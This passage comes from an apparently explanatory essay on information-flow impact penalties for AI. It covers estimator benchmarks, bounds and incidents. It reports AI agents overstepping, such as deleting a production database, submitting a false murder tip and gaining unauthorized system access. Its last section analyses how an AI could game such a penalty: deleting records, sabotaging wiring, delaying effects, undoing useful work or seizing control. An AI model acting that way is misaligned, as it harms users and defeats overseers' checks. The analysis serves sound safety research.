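They also estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles, and about −2 bits when they shuffled the pairs. They trained on about 68,000 pairs, and a guaranteed lower bound from that many could not have exceeded 39 bits.

Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *TENDE*, estimate transfer entropy using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The method has five steps:

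1. Divide the log into triples, each containing the world's next state, its recent past and the AI's recent actions.
2. Blur the next state with random noise, in amounts ranging from almost none to so much that nothing else is left.
3. Train a network to estimate, for each amount of noise, which way a blurred state should move to become more probable. This direction is called the score.
4. Compute the score twice, once using both the world's past and the AI's actions and once using only the world's past.
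5. Average the squared difference between the two scores over all the data and all amounts of noise.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\int_0^T \frac{g_\tau^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s_\tau(W_{t+1}\mid \text{past, actions}) - s_\tau(W_{t+1}\mid \text{past})\big\|^2\,d\tau$$

where $s_\tau$ is the score after blurring for a time $\tau$ and $g_\tau$ sets how fast the noise grows. If the actions are irrelevant, the two scores agree and the estimate is zero. Errors that affect both scores equally cancel out. Other errors can push the estimate either way, so it is not a lower bound and the theorem doesn't limit it.

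Estimating the flow in both directions between two single-variable series of 10,000 steps took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Because an AI's behaviour changes during training, a penalty would need repeated estimates.

### A test with 70 variables

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested their estimator, TENDE, on simulated systems whose true transfer entropy they could calculate. In one system, a source variable affects a target variable one step later, but only if the target's previous value was above a threshold. They combined 35 independent copies of this system, giving 35 source and 35 target variables and a true transfer entropy of 14.53 nats per step. In another version, only one pair was linked and the other variables were noise, so the true transfer entropy was 0.42 nats.

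The table compares TENDE with AGM, which fits an assumed form of distribution; MINE and TREET, which use the Donsker–Varadhan bound; and NPEET, which uses nearest neighbours. For TENDE, it gives the range of results across its four versions. All values are in nats.

| Estimator | 35 links, 10,000 steps (true value 14.53) | 35 links, 50,000 steps (true value 14.53) | One link, 10,000 steps (true value 0.42) |
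|---|---|---|---|
| TENDE | 4.65 to 6.94 | 10.33 to 10.86 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| AGM | 6.79 | 6.50 | 0.31 |
| MINE | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| NPEET | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| TREET | −0.63 | −1.08 | −3.52 |

With 10,000 steps and 35 links, every estimator missed more than half of the flow. With five times as much data, TENDE reached about 75% of the true value. AGM did not improve, probably because the system doesn't have the form that AGM assumes. TREET's negative results are impossible because transfer entropy can't be below zero.

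TENDE did not always underestimate. In a simpler system with linear links, it came within 0.15 nats of the true value of 4.47 when there were 35 copies. With one linear link among the noise variables, TENDE estimated 0.20 to 0.25 nats when the true flow was 0.13. A designer therefore can't correct the estimates by multiplying them by a constant.

Estimation is harder in a real environment than in the benchmark's stacked copies. In the benchmark, each source variable affects only its own target, after exactly one step, and the rules never change. An analyst who knew this could solve 35 small problems and add up the answers. In a real environment, an AI's effects may take an unknown time to appear, and some may depend on combinations of variables, as with the two staircase switches.

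Real environments can also be easier, because their variables often move together. For example, the positions of a few objects can determine most of the million pixels in a camera image. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) shows that neural estimators can be reliable when two sets of variables are related only through a few hidden factors. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of hidden factors, and as few as 256 samples were enough for 500 variables. The 35 independent links in the TENDE benchmark can't be reduced to a few factors in this way. The number of factors needed to describe an AI's influence depends on the AI. A thermostat affects a building through one temperature, but a chatbot talking to a million people about different things may affect them in too many ways for a few factors to capture.

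With real data, there is also no known true value to check an estimate against. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues applied their method to the recording of a sleeping patient that Schreiber had used. They found two to three times as much flow from breathing to heart rate as in the reverse direction over most of the time lags they tried, whereas Schreiber had found more from heart rate to breathing. Another estimator, Tigramite, gave values orders of magnitude smaller than all the others.

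### Giving rare events more weight

A designer worried about rare events might prefer a measure that emphasizes them. Rényi entropy does this with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_x p(x)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy. When $\alpha$ is below 1, rare events count for more. For example, when $\alpha$ is one half, an event with a probability of one in a million contributes $0.001$ to the sum, a thousand times its probability. Rényi transfer entropy uses Rényi entropies in place of the ordinary ones.

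Tabachová and colleagues tested how much data the nearest-neighbour method needs at different values of $\alpha$. For a normal distribution, 2,000 samples were enough when $\alpha$ was above 1. Values between 0.75 and 1 required more than 10,000 samples, values between 0.5 and 0.75 more than 100,000, and values between 0.4 and 0.5 a million. The estimate therefore needs more data as $\alpha$ falls and rare events get more weight.

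For some distributions, no amount of data is enough. When extreme values are common, as in data on floods and market crashes, Rényi entropy can be infinite for small $\alpha$. In one simulation, the target depended on the cube of the source, which produced many extreme values. With $\alpha$ below about 0.6, the measured flow was slightly higher for the weakest link than for the strongest, so a penalty using such an $\alpha$ would have ranked the systems in the wrong order.

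### Showing that the flow is low

An impact penalty fails if it misses influence, so a low estimate of information flow is useful only if the designer can trust that the flow is low. The designer has to show that no model could use the AI's actions to predict the world much better than is possible from the world's past alone. One model's failure to do this isn't proof, because a better model might succeed.

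The theorem of McAllester and Stratos also covers this case, because it applies to lower bounds on entropy. Suppose the world's next state has 1,000 bits of uncertainty given its past. After a million samples, a designer can guarantee only that about 47 of those bits remain once the AI's actions are known, so the actions might account for the other 953. A short list of possible actions would rule out a flow that large, because the flow can't exceed the information in the actions. But a chatbot that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle send 1,561 bits, which is more than 953.

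Less data is needed if every variable has a small, known number of values. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how many independent samples it takes to distinguish a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least $\varepsilon$, which is easier than measuring the amount. For the table with 10 million cells and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 nats, the paper's formula gives about 6 million samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with the 450 million steps needed to reduce the false flow to 0.01 nats.

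The number of samples needed still grows quickly with the number of variables. If the AI has ten on-or-off controls and the world has 20 on-or-off variables, the formula gives about 500 billion samples, even with only one step of history. Collecting them at one per second would take nearly 16,000 years. Seyfried and colleagues prove that, for tables of these proportions, no method can work with far fewer samples.

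Rare actions are a further problem, because the log may not contain them at all. If an AI takes some action with a probability of one in a million at each step, the chance that it never does so in a million steps is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

If a log of a million steps doesn't contain the action, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about three in a million per step. At the original rate of one in a million steps, 100,000 copies of the AI that each take 1,000 steps a day would perform the action about 100 times a day. Large-scale use can make such events "eventual certainties" (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). The frequency of these events doesn't determine how much harm each one does, but a measure computed from the log cannot include the effects of an action the log doesn't contain.

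*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses the AI's half of this problem. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero when an event's probability is far below one divided by the number of samples, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. The 2026 follow-up breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next give a total probability of one in a million, which a few hundred samples per stage can be enough to estimate. The designer has to specify the output beforehand, and the method estimates only the probability that the AI acts, not how the world would respond.

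### Describing the world more coarsely

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one, such as recording a room's average temperature instead of the temperature at every point. This can greatly reduce the data an estimate needs. Reducing the ten values to two shrinks the table from 10 million cells to 128, and the false flow then falls to 0.01 nats after 2,800 steps instead of 450 million.

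Using a simpler description of the world assumes that the AI's effects show up in that description. Suppose a designer records only a bank's total deposits. An AI that moves money from one customer's account to another leaves the total unchanged, so the information flow from the AI to the record is zero. Merging values can lower ordinary mutual information but cannot raise it, so any error from merging makes the estimate too low.

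Coarser records can also raise transfer entropy, because the analyst conditions on a less detailed past. Suppose an AI displays a room's exact temperature and does nothing else, while the designer records only whether the room is warm or cold. Someone who knows the room is warm can learn from the display that the temperature is just above the dividing line, so the room may soon count as cold. Because the display helps predict whether the room will be warm or cold, the AI gets a positive score for an effect it doesn't have.

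Researchers who record the activity of many neurons face the same rapid growth in combinations. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Leighton, 2026) describes several ways to handle it, including reducing the number of dimensions and assuming that neurons respond independently of one another once the stimulus is known. The equivalent for an AI would be to assume that each part of the world responds independently, given the AI's actions and the past. A hundred on-or-off variables would then need a hundred small tables instead of one with $2^{100}$ combinations of outcomes. The assumption fails when many things break at once, such as when a power cut stops every lift in a city.

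### Computing the flow inside a learned model

Another approach is to train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the past and the AI's action, and to compute the flow inside it. Simulated steps are cheap, so the designer can run billions of them and try actions that would be too dangerous to randomize in reality. If the model gives explicit probabilities, the designer can also calculate each simulated step's contribution directly:

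$$\log_2\frac{p(w\mid \text{past},a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid \text{past})\,p(w\mid \text{past},a')}$$

No count of rare combinations is needed, and averaging over the simulated steps gives the flow.

The result is the flow in the model, which equals the flow in the world only if the model responds to actions as the world does. Training only weakly encourages this, because getting right the one bit that depends on the AI barely improves a network's prediction of 1,000 bits. If the network ignores the action, the computed flow is zero. Comparing two separately trained models, one with the action and one without, can instead show a difference that the action did not cause. An error of 1% in either model's 1,000 bits is 10 bits, ten times the quantity the designer wants to measure.

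Simulation also adds no information about actions missing from the training data, such as fully opening the dam's gates. Running the model a billion times gives a precise estimate of what the network predicts, but that prediction may be far from how the river would behave.

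## Why can a large flow be harmless and a small one catastrophic?

Information flow is a measure of how finely an AI's actions determine what happens, not of whether the outcome is good or bad. Unlimited data and complete knowledge of cause and effect would not change this. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, whether it rings a doorbell or cuts off a city's electricity. A small flow does limit how much the AI's choices shift the probabilities of different outcomes, but that limit gives little protection when the worst outcome is enormously harmful.

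### The button and the note-taker

Amodei and colleagues base their objection to penalizing empowerment on two examples: a button that cuts power to a million homes and a bystander who writes down everything the agent does.

The button's score is low because of a general limit. For an action $A$ and an outcome $W$,

$$I(A\to W)\le H(A)\le \log_2(\text{number of available actions})$$

Seeing the outcome can't remove more uncertainty about the action than there was before. With two actions, press or don't press, the limit is 1 bit. The limit doesn't depend on the number of homes, so it is the same for a doorbell, which also has only those two actions.

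Recording the consequences in more detail doesn't raise the measured flow. A power cut would spoil food in one home, stop a lift in another and turn off a ventilator in a third. These differences come from the homes, not the button. Someone who inspected all million homes would learn a lot about the people who live there, but would still learn only whether the agent pressed the button, and nothing else about it.

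The notebook is at the opposite extreme because it is a perfect copy of the actions. Reading it removes all uncertainty about what the agent did, so the flow equals the full entropy of the actions. If a chatbot can send at most 1,561 bits in 100 words, saving those words to a log file is enough to bring the flow to that maximum.

A note-taker also hides everything else the agent can do. Suppose the designer counts both the notebook and the power grid as parts of the world. The information then splits into two terms:

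$$I(A;\text{notebook},\text{grid}) = I(A;\text{notebook}) + I(A;\text{grid}\mid\text{notebook}) = H(A) + 0$$

Someone who has read the notebook already knows whether the agent pressed the button, so the state of the grid adds no information, and the agent's empowerment is the same whether the button controls power to a million homes or isn't connected to anything. Leaving the notebook out of the calculation solves this, but it requires the designer to decide that electricity matters and notes don't, which is the kind of decision a measure in bits was meant to avoid.

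The wire-cutting measure of Janzing and colleagues can exceed the limit, which is why the button with a separate wire to each home scored a million bits. They list this under the heading "Strong effect of little information". But the score depends on the number of recipients, not the damage, so an AI that tosses a coin and texts the result to a million phones also scores a million bits.

### Cured and killed

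Suppose an AI in a hospital tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug. Of the patients who get it, 90% recover, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the rest die. The flow from the AI's choice to the outcome is $1-h(0.1) = 0.53$ bits per patient. The flow is also 0.53 bits in a second hospital where the drug is a poison, so that 90% of the patients who get it die and 90% of the others recover.

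A large flow can be harmless and a small one catastrophic because Ay and Polani's information flow doesn't depend on how good or bad the outcomes are. It is a sum with one term for each combination of action and outcome, and each term depends only on how often the AI takes each action and how probable that outcome is after each action. Relabeling the outcomes, such as by recording temperatures in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, therefore doesn't change the flow.

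Let $g$ be any one-to-one relabelling of the outcomes, meaning that no two outcomes get the same new name. Swapping "cured" and "killed" is one such relabelling. The new outcome is $g(w)$ exactly when the old one was $w$, so for every action

$$p(g(w)\mid do(a)) = p(w\mid do(a))$$

The sum for the relabelled world therefore has the same terms as the sum for the original world, possibly in a different order, so the totals are equal.

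The same argument works for transfer entropy, directed information, causation entropy, empowerment, causal information gain and the strength of a cut wire, as long as the relabelling also applies to the world's past. All of them are calculated from probabilities alone, and relabelling changes no probability. The designer can't fix this with a cleverer formula for turning bits into a penalty, because both hospitals supply the formula with the same number. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related theorem about people's goals and their empowerment.)

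Comparing the world with one in which the AI did nothing doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the chance of a power cut tonight is 1 in 10,000, and an AI causes one for certain. The divergence from the do-nothing forecast is $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits. Now suppose a storm leaves only a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding a power cut, and an AI prevents the cut. The divergence is also 13.3 bits.

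Opposite policies can score the same even within one world, not just across two hospitals. This matters because an AI works in only one world, and its designer needs to compare its possible policies there. Suppose patients have one of two equally common diseases, and there are two drugs, each of which cures one disease and kills patients who have the other. One AI reads the diagnosis and always gives the right drug. Another reads it and always gives the wrong one. If someone cuts the wire so that patients get a drug at random, half of them survive. With the wire intact, all patients survive under the first AI and none survive under the second, but the wire-cutting measure gives both AIs 1 bit. Ay and Polani's information flow gives both of them zero, because an experimenter who assigns the drugs at random finds that half the patients survive on each drug.

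A much simpler statistic can tell the two hospitals apart. The average causal effect, which Janzing and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own measure, is the change in an outcome's probability when somebody switches the cause on:

$$P(\text{cured}\mid do(\text{drug})) - P(\text{cured}\mid do(\text{no drug}))$$

The result is $+0.8$ in the first hospital and $-0.8$ in the second. The sign is useful only because someone has decided to count cures. Janzing and colleagues reject this statistic as a measure of causal strength because it can be zero when there is a real influence. In the two-disease example, it is zero because each drug cures half of all patients, so switching drugs has no average effect.

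### A rare press and a thousand digits

Suppose the agent with the power button presses it at random, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, and the power always goes out when it does. The flow per step is

$$h(0.0001) = 0.0001\times 13.29 + 0.9999\times 0.000144 = 0.0015\text{ bits}$$

Another AI dictates 1,000 random binary digits to a clerk, who writes them down and puts them in a drawer. The flow is 1,000 bits, about 680,000 times as much.

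Each press contributes 13.3 bits of surprise when it happens, but the average multiplies this by the probability of a press, 1 in 10,000. Expected harm is also an average and multiplies the harm of a power cut by the same 1 in 10,000, so this weighting is not a mistake in itself. The two averages differ because the harm can be arbitrarily large, while the surprise depends only on how rare the press is and grows very slowly. A press that is a million times rarer is only 20 bits more surprising.

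Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ points per bit and a power cut does 1 million points of damage, so the expected damage is 100 points per step. For the penalty to match this, $\lambda$ would have to be about 68,000, and the AI that dictates digits would then incur a penalty of 68 million points for doing no harm. If the dictation is worth 1,000 points, the AI will do it only when $\lambda$ is below 1. The penalty for the power button is then less than 0.0015 points per step, compared with 100 points of expected damage.

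There are several ways to give the rare press more weight, but none gets close to 1,000 bits:

- Charging for each event separately would make a press cost 13.3 bits. A single word chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would cost 15.6.
- Channel capacity, which ignores how often the agent actually presses, gives the button 1 bit.
- Rényi entropy with $\alpha$ set to one half, which emphasizes rare events, gives 0.029 bits. No value of $\alpha$ can give more than 1 bit, because there are only two possible outcomes.

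Janzing and colleagues rejected capacity partly because they wanted to measure the effect of changes that people often observe. This is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know what mostly drives a system, but a safety designer may care most about something the AI has never done.

### What a small flow guarantees

A small flow does rule something out. If knowing the AI's action barely changes the forecast of what happens next, then the AI's choices cannot, on average, be changing the probability of anything very much. The mathematics takes four steps:

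1. The flow is the average divergence between the forecast for a particular action and the forecast that averages over the AI's usual actions.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits how much two such forecasts can disagree. If their divergence is $D$ nats, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.
3. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. A flow of $I$ nats therefore limits the average shift in probability to $\sqrt{I/2}$.
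4. If losses lie between zero and some worst case $L_{\max}$, a shift in probability changes the expected loss by at most $L_{\max}$ times that shift.

Together these give

$$\text{average shift in expected loss}\;\le\; L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}$$

These are standard tools. An appendix to *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets* (2022) lists the facts behind the first, second and fourth steps. A proof in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to each observation and then averages the results. The limit doubles if the AI could also produce gains as large as the worst loss, and *Wiretap and Gelfand-Pinsker Channels Analogy and its Applications* (2017) uses this doubled limit.

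For the power button, 0.0015 bits is 0.0010 nats, which limits the average shift in probability to 2.3%. The true shift is much smaller. Someone who doesn't know what the agent did puts the chance of a power cut at 0.01%. A press raises this to 100%, but happens only once in 10,000 steps. On the other steps, not pressing lowers it from 0.01% to zero. The average shift is

$$0.0001\times 0.9999 + 0.9999\times 0.0001 = 0.02\%$$

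The limit is more than 100 times too high in this case, but a designer who knows only the number of bits can't lower it. Another AI might toss a coin to choose between two actions, one that makes a power cut 52.3% likely and one that makes it 47.7% likely. Its flow is also 0.0015 bits, but each action shifts the probability by the full 2.3 percentage points. Two AIs with the same flow can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 in their average effect on the chance of a power cut.

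Pinsker's inequality also limits how well anyone could work out what the AI did. *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013) uses it to set an upper bound on how accurately biologists can infer an ancestor's traits from those of its descendants. In the coin-tossing example, someone who sees only whether the power is on can guess the AI's action correctly at most 52.3% of the time.

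### When the worst loss is large

The guarantee is useful when the worst possible loss is small. Suppose an AI controls the heating in a hotel room, and the worst it can do is cost the hotel \$1,000 in refunds and repairs. With a flow of 0.0015 bits, its choices shift the expected loss by at most \$23 on average. The hotel could accept this without knowing what the AI does or which of its actions are harmful.

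Now suppose the worst loss is a power cut that does \$1 billion of damage. The same flow allows an average shift of \$23 million. The AI that tosses a coin between two actions would cause exactly that shift, while the rare press would cause one of \$200,000.

Lowering the flow enough to compensate is very difficult, because the limit depends on its square root. To keep the average shift in expected loss below $\varepsilon$, the designer needs

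$$I\le 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}}\right)^2$$

If $\varepsilon$ is \$100, the allowed flow is up to 0.029 bits for the heating system but only about $3\times10^{-14}$ bits for the power button. The button's allowance is a trillion times smaller because its worst loss is a million times larger. To stay within it, the agent could press the button at most about once in 2 quadrillion steps, although pressing it once in 20 million would keep the true shift below \$100. If the damage has no known upper limit, no positive flow guarantees that the shift stays below $\varepsilon$.

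The guarantee also weakens over time. The flow adds up from step to step, and once the total reaches 2 nats (2.9 bits), the limit on the shift in probability is 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. A chatbot could reach that total with its first word. With the power button, it takes about 2,000 steps, and by then there is an 18% chance that the agent has pressed it at least once.

Another weakness is that the guarantee compares each action with the AI's usual behaviour. An AI that presses the button at every step has a flow of zero and satisfies the limit perfectly. To rule this out, the designer can apply Pinsker's inequality to the worlds with the AI off and on. If the power never fails without the AI, the divergence of the "on" world from the "off" forecast is infinite, as with the perfectly wired lamp. In the other order, for the agent that presses once in 10,000 steps, the divergence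 is

$$D(P_{\text{off}}\,\|\,P_{\text{on}}) = -\ln(1-0.0001) = 0.0001\text{ nats}$$

This limits the AI's effect on the chance of a power cut to 0.7 percentage points per step, while the true effect is 0.01 percentage points. If the AI presses every time, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee, which is correct. But the limit still has to be multiplied by the worst loss.

In all these versions, someone has to estimate how bad the worst outcome could be. This may be easy for a thermostat, but for an AI that can write to anyone and run commands on other people's computers, it requires thinking through the kinds of damage the AI could do. The penalty was supposed to make listing them unnecessary.

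### A deleted database

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* explained that his customers use the software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some can't operate without it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the deletion took a single command and led to a 30-hour outage.

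Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the account, and sent Railway a three-line request to delete the volume. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had reported that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made them look unavailable.

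The choice of whether to send the request carries at most 1 bit. If an agent made this choice in one task out of 10,000, the flow would be 0.0015 bits per task, as with the power button. The text of the request is longer than one bit, but most of it is the standard wording for deleting any volume. A request to delete an unwanted test database would have differed only in the volume's ID. Abdelwahab observes that people know the difference between a live system and a test system even when the software treats them alike.

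The harm also depended on how Railway handled deletions. Customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both, as Tom's Hardware also reported. If an agent sent the same request today, the customer could cancel it within 48 hours. The agent's choice would still carry up to 1 bit, so Railway has made the action far less dangerous without necessarily changing the information flow.

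### A false murder tip

A few sentences can also cause trouble without deleting anything. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how the model filled in the site's form, suggesting it might have information about a killing.

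Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the roughly 30-word tip from Anthropic's report. The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

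Even if every word had been picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the tip would have carried only about 470 bits, less than half as many as the 1,000 digits in the clerk's drawer. A real witness who sent the same sentences would have produced the same flow. Counting bits can't distinguish the two tips, because a true statement and a false one can have the same wording and the same probability.

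This incident was unwelcome but not catastrophic. According to Fortune, the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The website kept a perfect copy, like the note-taker, but the flow to the detectives was zero. The police learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticized the company for taking two months to report it. In response to the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". A penalty would have had to apply to the tip before anyone knew whether a spam filter would stop it.

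### Half a billion transcripts

Companies that test AI models also create a huge information flow with almost no effect when they store what the models write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly from internal testing and training. Each transcript records a model's actions, so the archive works like the note-taker's notebook. If the models had written only 100 random words in each transcript, the flow into the archive would be about 750 billion bits.

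Anthropic knew of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To find similar cases, Anthropic used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

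This doesn't prove that everything else in the archive was harmless. An earlier, smaller search missed one of the four incidents, and the later search looked only for cases at least as serious as these. Many of the transcripts also came from models that had no way to affect the outside world. But this makes the archive a good test of a measure in bits, because nearly all of its flow went into storage and the models' few serious effects on outsiders account for almost none of it.

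To calculate that share, suppose somebody labels each transcript "yes" if it contains one of the four incidents and "no" if it doesn't. Only four of the 481 million labels are "yes", so each label carries about 0.00000024 bits. The labels for the whole archive come to about 113 bits, roughly as many as seven random words.

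## What would an AI do to lower an information-flow penalty?

An AI trained against an information-flow penalty would lower the number of bits in whatever way sacrifices the least task reward. Often that means becoming more predictable, which need not make it less harmful. It could also make its surroundings less reliable, destroy things, or delay its effects until nobody is measuring them. But if the measure is made more sensitive, every action counts as a large impact, and the AI either stops acting or behaves as if there were no penalty.

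### A chatty assistant and a fixed routine

Suppose a company wants an AI to answer customers' questions about their bills, and training could produce either of two policies. One is a chatty assistant that words each answer differently. Its random choice of words carries 50 bits per conversation, slightly more information than three words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The other sends every customer the same link to a help page and then deletes the customer's payment records. Customers rate both equally, so each earns 10 points per conversation.

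The second policy does the same thing every time, so its transfer entropy, directed information and interventional information flow are all zero. The penalised rewards are

$$R_{\text{chatty}} = 10 - 50\lambda \qquad R_{\text{fixed}} = 10 - 0$$

The harmful routine therefore scores $50\lambda$ points higher for any positive $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ widens the gap, although a designer worried about safety would normally do so. Even if the task reward deducted 5 points for deleting the records, the chatty assistant would score higher only if $\lambda$ were below 0.1.

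A policy that sends the link and deletes nothing also scores 10, so the penalty neither favours deleting the records nor discourages it. Any small advantage of deleting them, such as cheaper storage, would therefore be enough for the AI to do so. An empowerment penalty doesn't help either, because the AI has the same actions available under all three policies. Of the measures discussed so far, only a comparison with the AI doing nothing would detect the deletions.

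### Predictable presses and unreliable wires

Directed information cannot exceed the randomness in an AI's choices, so a chatbot could lower the penalty by always picking the most probable next word. An AI that is still learning could lower it by exploring less.

An AI can also lower the penalty while keeping its behaviour just as varied, by taking its randomness from something in the record. The agent that pressed the power button at random, once in 10,000 steps, had a flow of 0.0015 bits per step. Suppose it instead presses the button whenever the last four digits of a published share index are all zeros. The city loses power about as often as before, but if the record includes the index, the agent's transfer entropy and directed information are zero because it now follows a fixed rule. This works only against measures computed from records. Interventional information flow would still be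 0.0015 bits, because an experimenter would press the button without looking at the index.

Making outcomes noisier works against interventional information flow and empowerment too. Suppose a person again calls out "on" or "off" at random, ten times, and the AI earns 1 point whenever the lamp matches. The record covers the lamp but not the calls. Before starting, the AI can adjust the wiring so that the lamp disobeys the switch with any probability $\varepsilon$ it likes. If it then follows every call, its penalised reward is

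$$R(\varepsilon) = 10(1-\varepsilon) - 10\lambda\,\big(1-h(\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. With $\lambda$ at 1 point per bit, perfect wiring earns 10 points and costs 10. The best choice is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1+2^{1/\lambda}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

which leaves 5.85 points. The AI would damage the wiring until the lamp was wrong a third of the time. That does little harm to a lamp, but an AI with the same incentive and control of a hospital's drug pumps would make the doses unreliable.

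Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately accept some of this, since they count unpredictable effects, such as those of the voter's breakfast, as low impact. *Low impact* is an article on Arbital, a website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on alignment. It raises the worry that counting only foreseeable effects might allow an AI to release poison into the environment as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt.

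### Broken vases and delayed effects

An empowerment penalty applies to what an AI could do, so the AI can lower it by removing options. A vase that the AI can leave alone or break adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the penalty applies at each of 1,000 steps, leaving the vase intact adds up to 100 points of penalty, and breaking it at the start avoids nearly all of them. This is the destructive incentive that Amodei and colleagues warned about. Directed information doesn't create the same incentive, because an AI that leaves the vase alone has no flow to reduce.

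The designer could instead penalize only a fall in empowerment compared with the baseline, so that the agent would be penalized for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues considered this and found that an agent might avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the conveyor belt and putting a vase in its place. The agent might then have as much influence as before, even though the vase would break at the end of the belt.

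An AI could lower its penalty under any measure that covers a limited period by delaying its effects. Transfer entropy includes only the last few actions, and directed information over $n$ steps leaves out whatever happens at step $n+1$. An AI with access to a computer could schedule a command to run after the measured period ends.

The baseline that skips only the agent's latest action has a similar weakness. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline for that later step already has the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too and the agent receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future twice at each step, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in both. They add up the differences over all later steps but give distant ones less weight. If the weight falls by 1% per step,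 an effect that starts 500 steps later and lasts forever adds only 0.7% as much to the penalty as one that starts immediately.

Simulating an inactive agent also penalizes some actions that would have turned out fine. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent about to jump would be penalized for a bad landing, because in the simulation it can't prepare to land. They also describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

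### Effects outside the record

Every measure depends on a list of variables, and the AI isn't penalised for effects on anything else. Arbital calls the general problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a penalty rules out an AI's best plan, the next best is often a very similar plan that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. If one way of cutting costs shows up in the record and another doesn't, training will favour the second, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

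Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a huge list of varied measurements to guard against loopholes. They expect the difficulty of finding a loophole to rise fairly quickly as variables are added, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set all the variables to any values it chose, so the method has to stop the AI before it reaches that point.

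Some variables are worth including because only something powerful could affect them. Armstrong's *Low impact versus low side effects* (2017) gives the example of Venus's surface temperature. If an AI cures cancer and Venus warms by one degree, most people would accept the trade. But only an immensely powerful AI could have warmed Venus, so Armstrong would give that variable more weight than almost anything on Earth. A measure in bits doesn't supply such weights, so one bit of influence over Venus adds as much to the penalty as one bit of influence over a lamp.

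### Undoing the useful work

Comparing the world with one in which the AI did nothing detects the fixed routine that deletes records, but it gives the AI a reason to cancel the effects of its own work. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. If a coin flip had decided whether to turn the AI on, the death rate would give no information about the result. Armstrong imagines an AI that controls everyone's brains. This control changes a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but the AI can then make people behave in ways that bring all the other variables back towards the baseline.

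The comparison also fails if someone else would have done the same thing. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing the problem of a backup AI, which takes over a task whenever the first one stops. Each AI can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, however much the two change the world together. An AI could even build its own backup to lower its penalty.

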